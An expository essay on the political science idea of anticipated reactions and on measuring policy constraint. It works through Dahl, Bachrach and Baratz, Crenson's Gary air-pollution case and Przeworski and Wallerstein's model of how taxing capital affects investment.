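# Anticipated reactions and the measurement of policy constraint

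## Anticipated reactions and why constraint is hard to observe

In political science, the rule of anticipated reactions is the principle that an actor adjusts its conduct to the response it expects from another, who need not act at all. A government that expects investors to move money abroad after a tax rise may decide not to raise the tax. The investors have then shaped tax policy without making a phone call, donating to a campaign or selling government bonds. Carl Friedrich, a German-American political scientist, set out the rule in 1937, and scholars of power have argued about how to study it ever since.

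Anticipated reactions are hard to observe because they leave little evidence. If nobody drafts a bill because everybody can guess what would happen to it, researchers have no text, debate or vote count to study, as they would if the bill had failed. They have only a non-event, which is a proposal, decision or conflict that did not occur and whose absence needs explaining. Most absences need no explaining, since governments fail to propose countless things that nobody wants. A researcher who attributes a particular absence to fear of investors, firms, courts or voters has to show that the government would otherwise have acted.

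### Friedrich's rule

Suppose a mayor wants to charge for parking on the main shopping street. She expects the shopkeepers to fill the public gallery at the next council meeting and back her opponent at the next election, so she leaves the charge out of her budget. No shopkeeper has said anything to her. The council's minutes contain no parking charge, objection or vote, so a historian who reads them will find no trace of the shopkeepers' influence.

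Friedrich's example, in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), was British foreign policy. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, had remarked in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had counted the wrong thing, because officials asked themselves almost daily how Parliament and the public would take a move, and they usually guessed right, so they seldom had to back down. He also cited a case with far higher stakes. Before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, held back from announcing that Britain was prepared to fight alongside France and Russia because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it said so.

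Friedrich's formal wording differs slightly from the idea now called anticipated reactions. He wrote a rule of inference for observers, which holds that a person or group that has forced a government to reverse one or more decisions probably influences the whole setting. By this rule, one reversal like Venezuela suggests that officials made many quiet adjustments. That is a bold inference, because a single reversal shows that the public could punish the Foreign Office for a mistake, but not how often officials gave way beforehand, or over what. Friedrich returned to the rule in *Man and His Government* (1963), where a chapter title names both influence and the rule.

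### Dahl's definition and the counting of wins

The best-known definition of power from the same period comes from Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale. In *The Concept of Power* (1957) he proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He turned this into a subtraction:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

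Here M is the amount of A's power over B with respect to x, and P stands for probability. In one of his illustrations, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for the increase on national television and a 0.1 chance if the president does not. The president's power over this response by this means is the difference, 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and A has no power.

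Dahl's definition already contains a counterfactual, in the words "would not otherwise do", but the conditions he attached to it fit badly with Friedrich's rule. A must do something, B must respond afterwards, and some connection must link the two. With the mayor and the shopkeepers, the order is reversed. She holds back first, because of a protest that would have come later and never does. Subtracting the probabilities does not help either. The shopkeepers have not acted, so a researcher has no cases from which to estimate the first probability. The cases for the second, in which they do nothing, already reflect the mayor's fear of them. If she would drop the charge whether or not they lobbied, both probabilities equal one and M is zero. Nagel (1968), in *Some Questions about the Concept of Power*, made the general objection that Dahl's conditions exclude influence that works through anticipated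 reactions.

Dahl recognized a closely related problem. He and two colleagues had ranked 34 US senators by their influence over foreign policy and tax votes between 1946 and 1954. Nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before a vote, so the researchers used the votes themselves as a stand-in. But a senator could take no position, guess which way the majority would go and vote with it. Dahl called such a senator a "chameleon" and pointed out that one who always guessed correctly would get the top rank, even though the Senate had power over him and he had none over it. Dahl thought this was easy to solve conceptually, by leaving out such votes, but harder to solve in research, because someone would have to observe the senators before the roll call.

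In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl used a rougher test: how often a person successfully starts a policy, with or without opposition, or vetoes one that others have started. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two political scientists at Bryn Mawr College, criticized this test in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), using New Haven's Citizens Action Commission as one of their examples. Dahl had noted that the mayor, Richard Lee, was very good at judging what the commission would support or reject, and that it neither started nor vetoed any of his actual proposals. He concluded that the commission was close to powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the same record would fit a commission so powerful that Lee never brought it anything it would oppose. They had no proof that it was powerful, but they argued that a count of zero vetoes cannot show which reading is right.

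A tally of wins can also make a weak actor look strong. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, imagined a president who submits to Congress only the bills that a majority of lawmakers will find palatable. All of them pass, but it would be odd to conclude that he has power over Congress when he has trimmed his programme to suit it. If he wants ten bills and Congress would pass four, sending only those four gives him a success rate of 100 percent. A bolder president who sends all ten gets the same four laws but a success rate of 40 percent, and a scorecard based on that rate will rank him far below the cautious one.

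### Nondecisions

Bachrach and Baratz objected to more than Dahl's arithmetic. They accepted that A exercises power by taking part in decisions that affect B. But they argued in *Two Faces of Power* that A also exercises power by building up values and institutional practices that confine public debate to matters harmless to A, so B never gets to raise the harmful ones. They called the result a nondecision, meaning that somebody or something keeps a matter off the agenda, so nobody ever openly decides it.

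In the later article, Bachrach and Baratz write that dominant values, accepted rules of the game, existing power relations and the instruments of force can, alone or together, prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. They take a real example from two sociologists' study of a small rural American town, given the pseudonym "Springdale". The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, knowing that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professional people.

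Springdale shows how closely nondecisions resemble Friedrich's rule and how they differ from it. The administrators considered the likely response and kept quiet, which is anticipation in Friedrich's sense, and Bachrach and Baratz conceded that this was itself a decision. The town, however, had made no decision, because nobody there ever ruled on the schools' complaints. A nondecision need not involve any such calculation. People may grow so used to the rules of the game that a complaint never becomes a proposal that someone could then decide not to make. Nondecisions are therefore broader than anticipated reactions and harder to document, and some critics have held that nobody can study them at all.

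In a footnote to their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz suggested a companion to Friedrich's rule, the "rule of misanticipated reactions". A person grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another wants, then finds that he misread the other's wishes or that the other never meant to impose any penalty. The mayor's shopkeepers, for example, might have welcomed a parking charge that freed up spaces for customers. She held back because of what she believed about them, so a researcher who established their true opinion would still not know how constrained she had been. Which policies she leaves out is a factual question that depends on her belief, though whether to credit the shopkeepers with power that they did not know they had, and would not have used, is partly a question of definition.

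### Structural and instrumental power

Much of the later research concerns business and separates two ways that firms and investors influence a government. Instrumental power works through deliberate political action such as lobbying, donations or media campaigns. Structural power arises without lobbying, because policymakers expect investment or production to fall. Charles Lindblom, in *The Market as Prison* (1982), argued that market economies punish unwelcome reforms automatically, because firms that expect lower profits cut investment and jobs without intending to discipline the government. Fred Block, in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), argued that the people who run a state protect business confidence out of self-interest, because their revenue and their hold on office depend on a healthy economy.

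Instrumental power tends to leave records, such as meetings in diaries, entries in donation registers and advertisements. Structural power is a case of anticipated reactions, and it may leave no trace outside the minds of a few ministers and officials. In practice, the two mix. Dahl observed, in a passage that Bachrach and Baratz later quoted against him, that New Haven's mayors found it useful to appoint businessmen to the city's Board of Finance so that business would trust their financial policies. The appointments gave those businessmen direct influence over the budget, but the mayors made them to win the confidence of businessmen who were not on the board.

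### When a government proposes a policy

A simple decision rule makes the measurement problem easier to see. Let b be the benefit that a government expects from a policy, in whatever terms it cares about: votes, revenue, the good of the country. Let p be the probability that somebody punishes the government for proposing it, and c the cost of that punishment to the government. The government proposes the policy when

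b > p × c

and otherwise leaves it alone. The rule treats the status quo as worth zero, and it assumes a government that minds an even chance of losing ten exactly as much as a certain loss of five. Both are simplifications. The reasoning is standard in the theory of choice, and the sociologists Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, use it to explain why people comply before anyone has threatened them. They weight the value of each outcome by the probability that a person privately assigns to it. A prize or penalty of 100 with a probability of 0.001 therefore moves people less than a certain one of 10.

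Now suppose a government has ten possible policies, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Investors will punish each one with probability one half. Only the severity of the punishment varies.

| Cost of a punishment (c) | Expected cost (p × c) | Policies proposed | Punishments on average | Total benefit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 36 |
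| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

When a punishment costs the government 4, it gives up only the two least valuable policies, and investors punish four of the eight it proposes. When a punishment costs 16, the government gives up eight policies and investors punish it once. At 20, it proposes nothing, so investors never punish it. From row to row, the constraint grows stronger and punishments become rarer, so measuring investors' power by counting capital flights or bond sell-offs would rank the four situations in reverse order.

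Changing the probability instead of the cost gives a different pattern. If c stays at 10 and p is 0.2, the government proposes eight policies and suffers 1.6 punishments on average. If p is 0.8, it proposes two and also suffers 1.6 on average. The count is zero when p is 0, because nobody punishes any of the ten policies, and also when p is 1, because the government proposes none of them. So the same number of punishments can come from a light constraint or a heavy one, and a count of zero can mean that the government is either unconstrained or fully constrained.

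Dividing punishments by proposals helps in this second example because it recovers p. It doesn't help with the table, where investors punish half of the proposals in every row that has any. It also misleads when p differs between policies, as it surely does in practice. A government tends to propose policies it expects to go unpunished, so the share of its proposals that are punished understates how often the policies it withheld would have been.

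The rule also covers mistaken beliefs, because the p that matters is the government's own estimate. If c is still 10 and the true probability is 0.2, but ministers are certain that they will be punished, they propose nothing. They lose eight policies that would have been worth the risk, and they cannot discover their error, because only a proposal could have tested it. The opposite mistake is much easier to see. Ministers who believe the probability is 0.2 when it is 0.8 propose eight policies and are punished 6.4 times on average. A burst of capital flight may therefore reflect a government's poor judgement rather than an increase in investors' power.

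Samuel and Zelditch reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their theory, open demands, threats and penalties become less common as each side learns what the other wants and will do, and they return when one side's expectations no longer match the other's intentions. The two sociologists admit that they built the theory to reproduce certain intuitions about power, including that it becomes less visible as it settles. The theory therefore explains how power could become less visible, but it is not evidence of how often that happens.

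### Policy space and the need for a counterfactual

The decision rule gives a definite meaning to "policy space", a term that politicians and economists often use loosely. A government's policy space is the set of policies it could adopt without expecting a cost it is unwilling to bear. A policy that the government wants (b > 0) lies inside the space if b is greater than p × c, and outside it otherwise. In the table, the space shrinks from eight policies to five, then two, then none. The rule does not classify policies for which b is zero or less, because the government would not adopt them even if nobody threatened to punish it.

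That last case causes most of the difficulty in observing constraint. If a government has proposed two policies and been punished once, a researcher can't tell from the public record whether it wanted ten policies and gave up eight, like the government in the third row, or only ever wanted those two. The eight missing proposals are strategic restraint in the first case, but in the second they may reflect a shared belief that the policies are bad.

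To tell the two governments apart, a researcher needs to know what each would have proposed if nobody had threatened it. This counterfactual is part of the idea of constraint, whatever method the researcher uses. *Power and Luck* sets out the argument of the political theorist Brian Barry, who called power "an inherently counterfactual notion" and distinguished it from luck. For Barry, luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, while power depends on how much opposition you could overcome. Investors who face a government with no wish to tax them are lucky. They may also be powerful, but their low tax bill does not prove it.

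Nobody can observe the same government in the same year both with and without the threat. Researchers therefore need either a comparative baseline, meaning a place or period free of the constraint, or documents that show what ministers wanted and why they dropped it. Either way, they must first decide which constraint the counterfactual removes. A government that fears capital flight might propose a wealth tax if investors could not move their money, or if they could but the neighbouring countries taxed wealth too. These two counterfactuals could give different answers. Removing the threat from investors also leaves the constraints from courts and voters in place, so the government's proposals might barely change even though its fear of investors was real.

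The benefit b may not stay fixed either. A party that has ruled out a wealth tax for thirty years will probably have stopped training people to design one and selecting candidates who want it. If the threat vanished overnight, the party might still not propose one. Researchers comparing proposals over a few months would then find no constraint, but might find a large one over a generation.

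## Clean air rules in Gary and East Chicago

Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, at the southern end of Lake Michigan. In the mid-twentieth century their air was about equally dirty. East Chicago passed an ordinance to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary had none until 1962. Matthew Crenson, a political scientist, tried to explain the difference in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), a book about why so many American cities were slow to make a political issue of their dirty air. He also wanted to show that researchers could study a nondecision, which several prominent colleagues thought was impossible.

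### U.S. Steel's reputation in Gary

The United States Steel Corporation began building Gary as a company town in 1906, and decades later the city's economy still depended on the company's mill. East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power was enough to stop people in Gary from raising the issue of dirty air, without the company having to use that power. If he was right, their silence was a case of anticipated reactions.

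The sociologist Steven Lukes (1974) gives a full summary of Crenson's account in *Power*. For a long time, nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution. Then activists did, but they made no progress for several years, partly because they could not get U.S. Steel to take a position. One of them remembered executives who nodded, agreed that air pollution was terrible and did nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight," he said, "then something might have been accomplished!" Finally, the threat of state or federal action pushed the city into passing an ordinance, and Crenson thought that U.S. Steel influenced its content without taking any action.

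Lukes writes that the company managed all this without entering politics. Crenson writes more carefully that it "seldom intervened directly" in the work of Gary's air pollution policymakers. The difference matters because speaking privately to an official would be an exercise of instrumental power, and putting activists off with evasive answers is also an action by the company. Anticipated reactions best explain the first stage, when nobody had yet asked U.S. Steel for anything.

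### East Chicago as a stand-in for Gary

Gary's inaction alone is weak evidence of U.S. Steel's influence, since residents may not have cared about smoke, so Crenson compared the city with East Chicago. In a matched comparison, a researcher looks for two places that are alike in everything likely to affect the outcome except the suspected cause, and uses what happened in one to estimate what would have happened in the other. If the two cities differed only in U.S. Steel's dominance, Gary would have acted in about 1949 without that dominance, and the company's reputation delayed the ordinance by about 13 years.

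They differed in more than that, however. The table adds population figures from the 1950 census to the features that Crenson compared.

| | East Chicago | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution ordinance | 1949 | 1962 |
| Level of air pollution | similar | similar |
| Steel companies | several | one dominant |
| Party organisation before the ordinance | not strong | strong |
| Population in 1950 | about 54,000 | about 134,000 |

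City size is unlikely to explain why Gary acted later than East Chicago. Gary was larger, and larger cities usually have more staff and money for regulation, so Gary should have acted first if size were the reason.

Party organisation is a more serious rival explanation, because it differed between the cities along with the number of steel companies. A comparison of only two cities cannot establish which difference caused the delay, or whether both did.

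The comparison also cannot separate the effect of U.S. Steel's reputation from the effects of the number of employers in each city. If U.S. Steel had closed its mill, Gary would have lost its main source of income, whereas East Chicago could have lost one mill and kept the others. The cost c in the previous section's decision rule was therefore higher in Gary. Its officials might have held back for fear of losing jobs even if they thought the company had no interest in local politics. That would still be a case of anticipated reactions, but it would be caused by the city's dependence on one firm rather than the firm's reputation for getting its way. Several firms may also find it harder to resist a rule together, since each can leave the effort to the others.

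East Chicago was a steel town too, and faced a lighter form of the same constraint. Its council might have acted sooner, or passed a stronger rule, if nobody there had made steel. The 13-year gap between the two cities could therefore understate the full effect of industry on Gary. Pressure from the state and federal governments also helped end Gary's delay. If that pressure had come later, the gap would probably have been longer, even though U.S. Steel would have been no more powerful.

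In *Rational Choice and Political Power*, the political scientist Keith Dowding attributes the difference in timing largely to chance. East Chicago happened to have an able man in its public attorney's office who could have earned more in private practice. Gary got its own persistent campaigner later, one whose respiratory disease gave them a personal interest in clean air. A comparison of only two cities can't easily rule this explanation out.

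### Interviews in 51 cities

Crenson next tested his ideas on 51 American cities, using interviews with political leaders. He measured industry's power by its reputation among these leaders rather than by the number of disputes it had won. This measure suits his theory, in which officials hold back because of what they believe about a company.

Crenson found that air pollution tended not to become a major issue in cities where industry had a reputation for power. It also seemed less likely to become one where industry kept quiet about it. Neither the level of pollution nor the social make-up of the population fully explained the differences between cities. Crenson argued that clean air has trouble attracting support anywhere because the costs of control fall heavily on a few firms, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone. He also found that cities preoccupied with business and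 industrial development tended to ignore dirty air, which suggests that one issue can crowd out another even if no one opposes the second.

These results help against Dowding's explanation. Energetic lawyers and campaigners with bad lungs should turn up about as often in cities with powerful industries as in other cities, so luck of that kind would not produce the pattern Crenson found. (It might if such people gave up or moved away where industry looked too strong, but then they would be responding to the very reputation he was studying.)

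The survey also suggests that party organisation is a weaker explanation of Gary's delay than the two-city comparison implies. A strong party generally hurt the pollution issue's chances, because clean air does not yield the specific favours that party machines trade in. But where industry was reputedly powerful, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Crenson argued that this was because the party could use the issue to bargain for industry's influence. Gary had both a strong party and a powerful company, so if Gary followed the pattern for such cities, its party should have helped clean air onto the agenda.

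Ignorance of the problem is another possible explanation, but an unlikely one for Gary. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, a study of the city's water pollution, remarks that even a casual traveller would notice Gary's bad air. But people can see smoke without thinking a council could do anything about it. Crenson believed that local institutions and leaders partly determine what residents choose to care about. If he was right, weak public concern in a company town may itself result from the company's position. A researcher who compared only cities with equally worried residents would then miss part of the company's effect.

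The survey's main weakness is that it does not establish the direction of cause and effect. Local leaders may call industry powerful because they have noticed that nobody regulates it. Firms have no reason to comment on a rule that nobody has proposed, so their silence may be a result of the lack of an issue rather than one of its causes. Interviews showing that industry's reputation for power came before the inaction would help, but a correlation between the two does not show which came first.

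A reputation for power can also be a poor guide to who wins. *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (Wolfinger, 1971) cites research in Seattle that used reputations to identify a ruling group of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a "right-to-work" law, which unions oppose, but they were afraid to support it in public, and it failed. Their silence is an example of anticipated reactions among people who were thought to be powerful.

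### Wolfinger and Polsby

Wolfinger's article criticizing Bachrach and Baratz came out in the same year as Crenson's book. He observed that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, and he thought there were good reasons for this. The idea relied on unrealistic assumptions about political life, it required data that were hard or impossible to get, and even the available data would not support sensible conclusions about who had power.

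One assumption he criticized was that a city's social and economic elites are the same people. By Dahl's criteria, New Haven had 231 social notables and 238 economic notables, and only 24 people were in both groups. This is good evidence against careless claims about a single ruling class, but it does little to weaken Crenson's argument, which requires only one large company and a town that depends on it.

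The objection about data is stronger. Bachrach and Baratz had themselves admitted that questioning the people involved would not help much, because some would be unaware of what was going on and others would want to hide it. Crenson avoided part of this problem by looking at what a similar city did. Wolfinger even mentions in a footnote another scholar's suggestion that comparison might identify nonevents in a particular place. But comparison does not show what an official in Gary was thinking in 1950.

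Wolfinger had two doubts about inference. The first was that the concept of a nondecision had become so broad that almost anything could count as one. In their later research on Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had applied the label both to conservative appointments to city boards and to liberal majorities on city task forces. This objection does not apply to Crenson, who named one policy and recorded whether and when a city adopted it. The second is harder to answer. Suppose a researcher has a theory of how people would behave if left to themselves, and they behave differently. Either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

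Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's, had raised a related problem in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963). Every event has countless alternatives that did not happen, and a researcher must decide which of them deserve an explanation. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get, and he thought the methods Dahl used in New Haven could detect many of those. He objected to outsiders listing missing policies that residents had not asked for, because the researcher's own politics would then shape the results.

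The example of East Chicago is a partial reply to both men. This neighbouring city, with a similar population, had adopted clean air rules, so Crenson did not have to invent them as something that steelworkers and their families ought to want. Their adoption also makes it less likely that his theory of what people would do was simply wrong. But this reply works only for policies that some comparable place has tried. If every steel city in the country had avoided clean air rules, Polsby's question would be just as hard to answer as before.

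### Whether people would rather not be poisoned

Lukes used the case to defend a broader theory of power. Earlier theories covered winning open conflicts and keeping matters off the agenda. Lukes added a third dimension, in which the powerful influence what other people want, so that no conflict arises. He accepted that anyone who claims this has happened must justify the claim that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify how someone prevented them from doing so. He thought Crenson had done both.

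For the counterfactual, Lukes relied on the simple assumption that, other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned. They may prefer this even if they never say so. He also replied to Polsby and Wolfinger that difficulty in proving an exercise of power does not show that none took place. That is true, but the researcher still has to prove that power was exercised.

In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) praised both Crenson and Lukes and conceded that they might have been wrong to define people's interests only by what people felt or wanted. Other scholars were much less willing to let an outsider decide what people's interests are. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) recall that critics attacked the idea of "real interests" as anti-empirical, paternalistic or covertly Marxist. Clean air is about the easiest case for Lukes, who acknowledged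 that the counterfactual is much harder to justify when the missing policy concerns equality or justice.

Even in Gary, his argument depended on the assumption that pollution control did not have to mean unemployment. Many people in the city seem to have thought it might. According to Andrew Hurley's *Environmental Inequalities* (1995), a history of postwar Gary that draws on union files and interviews with former steelworkers, everyone in the 1940s at first put economic security ahead of clean air and water. Greer adds that this worry was reasonable, because the cost of pollution equipment often contributed significantly to decisions to phase out older steel mills, and working people had reason to suspect that they would end up paying for environmental reforms.

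Someone can dislike being poisoned and still prefer it to losing a job, which weakens Lukes's claim that U.S. Steel kept residents from acting on an obvious interest. But the company still constrained policy if residents stayed silent only because they expected it to respond to a clean air rule by cutting jobs. Their silence would then be strategic restraint rather than a shared belief. So the jobs objection counts against an argument about hidden interests but fits Friedrich's rule rather well. To estimate how many residents were in each position, Crenson would have needed to know what they would have supported if their jobs were guaranteed.

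### Power, luck and intention

Dowding also objects that U.S. Steel may have benefited from luck rather than power. Everybody in Gary breathed the air, so each resident could leave the campaigning to somebody else, and the company could profit from their failure to organise without causing it. In a later exchange with Dowding, Lukes replied that this view of power is too narrow, because power can work through inaction and can be most effective when it is hardest to observe.

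This is partly a dispute about words. The causal part cannot explain the delay by itself, because East Chicago's residents were also tempted to let others do the campaigning and still got their ordinance.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, accepted that a researcher may properly ask why a community failed to act. He admired Crenson's argument and ingenuity but thought the survey reduced 51 communities to "little more than statistical artifacts". He also objected that the idea of nondecisions mixes up covert control with a general bias in how a community does its business. He wanted researchers to show that inaction was intentional before counting it as evidence about power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that Debnam contradicted himself by saying both that researchers could observe nondecisions through ordinary studies of decision-making and that nondecisions were non-events nobody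 could observe.

His demand for intention is too strong if it applies to U.S. Steel, because officials could fear the company whether or not it intended anything. But it is hard to dismiss if it applies to the officials, because neither the 13-year gap nor the survey correlation can establish that any of them held back deliberately.

Greer's study of water pollution offers evidence of officials' motives and shows that fear of U.S. Steel was only one reason they did not act. Richard Hatcher promised a local water pollution law when he ran for mayor of Gary in 1967, but did nothing to bring one in. Greer found that officials in City Hall had a "tacit fear" of a fight with U.S. Steel, largely because they thought pressure might make the company leave. He gave four other reasons: Hatcher at first controlled neither the health board nor the council, his aides gave the matter low priority, the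 public was not pressing for action, and officials knew little about what was happening to the river. The currents also carried the mill's discharges towards Chicago's water supply and away from Gary's.

During the same years, Hatcher's administration made a serious effort to control the mill's air pollution, and a court upheld a strong order against the company by the city's air pollution board. The same mill polluted both the air and the water, so fear of U.S. Steel cannot by itself explain why Hatcher acted on air pollution but not on water pollution. That fear may have led him to act on only one of the two, and if so, he chose the one that mattered most to his voters.

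## Investors who see a tax coming: a model and a test in sixteen democracies

Officials in Gary worried about one company leaving town, but a national government has to think about thousands of investors. Many theorists, including both Marxists and free-market economists, have concluded that no government, whatever its party, can take much from the owners of capital. Political scientists call this claim the structural dependence thesis.

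In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), the political scientists Przeworski and Wallerstein built a formal model to check whether the thesis follows from investors' self-interest. They concluded that the thesis is false once a government has suitable taxes and transfers in place, but may be true while investors are still expecting those taxes.

### Two ways to tax profits

The model has wage earners, owners of capital and a government. Wage earners live on their wages and any transfers. Owners collect the profits and divide them between consumption and investment. The government sets the taxes and transfers. Each owner compares consuming a dollar today with what it would return later if invested, and the equilibrium is the level of investment that results from these choices under a given tax.

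In a simplified version of the model with round numbers, an economy produces 100 a year from a capital stock of 400. Wages are 60 and profits are 40, so capital earns 10 percent. Suppose that owners withdraw 5 percent of their capital, or 20, to spend each year, whatever return it earns after tax. Growth theorists get this behaviour by assuming logarithmic utility, which means that each extra percent of consumption is worth the same to a rich owner as to a poor one. Without any tax, owners consume the whole 20 and invest the other 20 of profit. If the government taxes uninvested profits, the tax comes out of the 20 they withdraw, and they consume what is left.

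| Tax, with the revenue going to wage earners | Wage earners consume | Owners consume | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 percent of all profits | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 percent of uninvested profits | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 percent of uninvested profits | 78 | 2 | 20 |

A tax of 25 percent on all profits raises 10. Owners still consume 20, so investment falls by the whole 10. Wage earners are better off at first, but the capital stock now grows by 2.5 percent a year instead of 5 percent. If output and wages grow at the same rate as capital, wage earners will be worse off after seven years than if the government had not taxed profits.

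This is the strong form of the structural dependence thesis. *Class struggle and distribution in the United States* (Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani 2025) quotes two of the thesis's best-known theorists, Przeworski and Wallerstein, as writing that any additional income for wage earners "reduces total investment, dollar for dollar". But the thesis fails if the government lets owners deduct whatever they invest and taxes only the rest. At 50 percent, such a tax also raises 10 for wage earners, and investment stays at 20.

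The deduction works because the government bears the same share of an investment's cost as it later takes of the proceeds. At a rate of 50 percent, it in effect covers half the cost by forgoing tax, then takes half the proceeds. The owner pays half as much and gets half as much, so an investment that was worth making before the tax is still worth making. This is also true at 90 percent, but not at 100 percent, because owners who could never consume anything would have no reason to invest. This is why Przeworski and Wallerstein claim that "virtually any" division of consumption is compatible with continued private investment.

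Real tax offices would struggle to enforce a 90 percent tax on consumption, because owners would try to pass off cars and houses as investments. The model's results also depend on how owners respond to returns, and *Structural Dependence* (1994), a research note on redistribution when capital can leave the country, calls the model "very sensitive to a set of restrictive assumptions".

### While the tax is on its way

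The deduction protects investment only if the tax rate is the same when owners invest as when they take out the proceeds. Suppose an owner has 100 of profit that will grow to 110 in a year if invested. Under a steady 40 percent tax, the owner can take out 60 after tax today or 66 next year. Investing therefore returns 10 percent, the same as with no tax.

Now let the rate be zero today and 40 percent next year. The deduction is worthless today because there is no tax to deduct anything from. Investing costs the owner the full 100 and returns only 66, a loss of 34 percent. In general, if r is the return before tax, t₀ is today's rate and t₁ is next year's,

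after-tax return = (1 + r) × (1 − t₁) / (1 − t₀) − 1

When the two rates are equal, they cancel out, however high they are. When t₀ is zero and r is 10 percent, any rate above about 9 percent next year turns the gain into a loss. An owner who left the money in the firm would need six years at 10 percent to get back above 100 after the new tax. Even if owners think the tax has only a one-in-four chance of passing, 100 invested today is worth 99 on average.

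Przeworski and Wallerstein's second result is that even if a policy would redistribute income without reducing investment once in force, it reduces investment while people expect it but it has not yet taken effect. They call this dependence "dynamic", as opposed to the "static" dependence they reject.

A government already in office could reduce the effect of the coming tax on investment by paying 40 towards every 100 invested until the tax began. The owner would then put in 60 and get back 66. This subsidy would be expensive, and an opposition party could not pay it, even though investors may start to worry as soon as that party leads in the polls.

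The waiting period before a tax is more dangerous when owners can invest abroad. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995), Wallerstein and Przeworski found that free movement of capital tightens the limits on taxing it only when investors expect taxes to rise. Suppose the same owner, under the steady 40 percent tax, takes the money out, pays the tax and invests the remaining 60 in a country that offers 10 percent and does not tax it. The owner ends up with 66, the same as by staying. If the tax is still a year away, the owner can send the whole 100 abroad and have 110 next year, against 66 at home.

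Most rich countries had cut their corporate tax rates since 1975, and the 1995 article responded to a common explanation, that capital had become too mobile to tax. Capital outflows from thirteen leading industrial countries did grow, from an average of $52 billion a year in the 1970s to $444 billion in 1989, according to the 1994 note. By Wallerstein and Przeworski's reasoning, those flows did not by themselves stop a government from taxing profits, provided it used the right tax and investors believed the rate would not change.

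### Dips without laws

Constraint is hard to measure because the damage occurs before the law exists. Suppose a government announces the 40 percent tax one year and introduces it the next. Investment falls in the first year, when the rate is zero, and recovers in the second, when the rate is 40 percent. A researcher who compared investment with the tax in force each year would conclude that high taxes encourage investment.

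If the fall in investment frightens the government into dropping the plan, the tax rate never changes. Investment still dips, but nothing in the tax records explains why, and a researcher could easily attribute the dip to the business cycle. If ministers foresee this reaction and never announce the plan, investment does not dip at all. Abandoned plans are therefore more useful to researchers than plans that nobody dared to mention, but only if the researchers can date when investors began to expect the tax. Statute books do not record that date, but researchers might be able to infer it from newspapers, party programmes and market prices.

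The size of a dip is also hard to interpret because it depends on both the tax rate and how likely investors thought the tax was. A 10 percent tax that is certain to pass leaves the owner's 100 worth 99, and so does a 40 percent tax with a one-in-four chance of passing. A modest plan from a government with a large majority could therefore cause as large a dip as a radical plan from a government that was about to fall.

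### Swank's test

In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank (1992) examined how governments respond to investment. If politicians depend on private investment, they should cut taxes when it is low. Swank tested whether the rate of business investment was related to the tax burden on companies and, separately, to personal income taxes in 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. He also tested whether the relationship changed in economic crises and under different political conditions.

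Low business investment was associated with lower corporate tax burdens, and the reductions were larger during crises. Personal income taxes also fell after low investment, but only in periods of economic stress. These results fit the thesis, but the response was "relatively small", and Swank concluded from his analysis of political conditions that governments have choices. He suggested that some governments may ease taxes on companies as part of a package that also serves their core supporters.

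Swank's results are good evidence against the idea that investors dictate tax policy year by year, but weaker evidence about anticipated reactions, because he measured how governments respond to low investment that has already occurred. A government that predicted investors' reactions as well as New Haven's mayor predicted his commission's would never provoke such a fall in investment. A small average response could therefore mean that governments had considerable freedom to set taxes, or that most of them had already adjusted their policies to suit investors.

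The correlation could also arise without any fear of investors. Many governments in those two decades believed in cutting taxes during a slump to get people spending again. If finance ministers cut taxes for that reason, Swank's data would look the same. This explanation applies especially to the cuts in personal income tax, which reached wage earners as well as owners.

Przeworski and Wallerstein had raised a more basic objection before Swank published. They argued that comparing what different governments did cannot show what governments could have done, since "we cannot know whether the observed differences exhaust the realm of possibility". If sixteen countries tax companies at between 30 and 50 percent, a rate of 60 percent may be impossible, or no country may have tried it. Swank nevertheless thought that routine interactions between politics and the economy were a crucial test of the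 thesis. Both points are reasonable. Routine data can show whether investment and taxes are related as the thesis requires, which a model alone cannot do, but they cannot show the limits of what governments could do.

### Later tests

Economists have since measured the link from policy to investment more directly. *Fiscal Policy, Profits, and Investment* used data on 18 rich countries from 1960 to 1996 and related investment to current and expected profits. When public spending, excluding interest payments, rose by one percentage point of GDP, investment as a share of GDP fell by 0.15 points immediately and by a cumulative 0.74 points after five years. When the extra money went on government wages, the falls were 0.48 and 2.56 points. Taxes had a smaller effect on investment than spending did. The study's explanation is that public hiring pushes up private-sector wages and so reduces profits.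 On this evidence, investors do respond to policy, but a government that considered only its tax plans would overlook much of its effect on investment.

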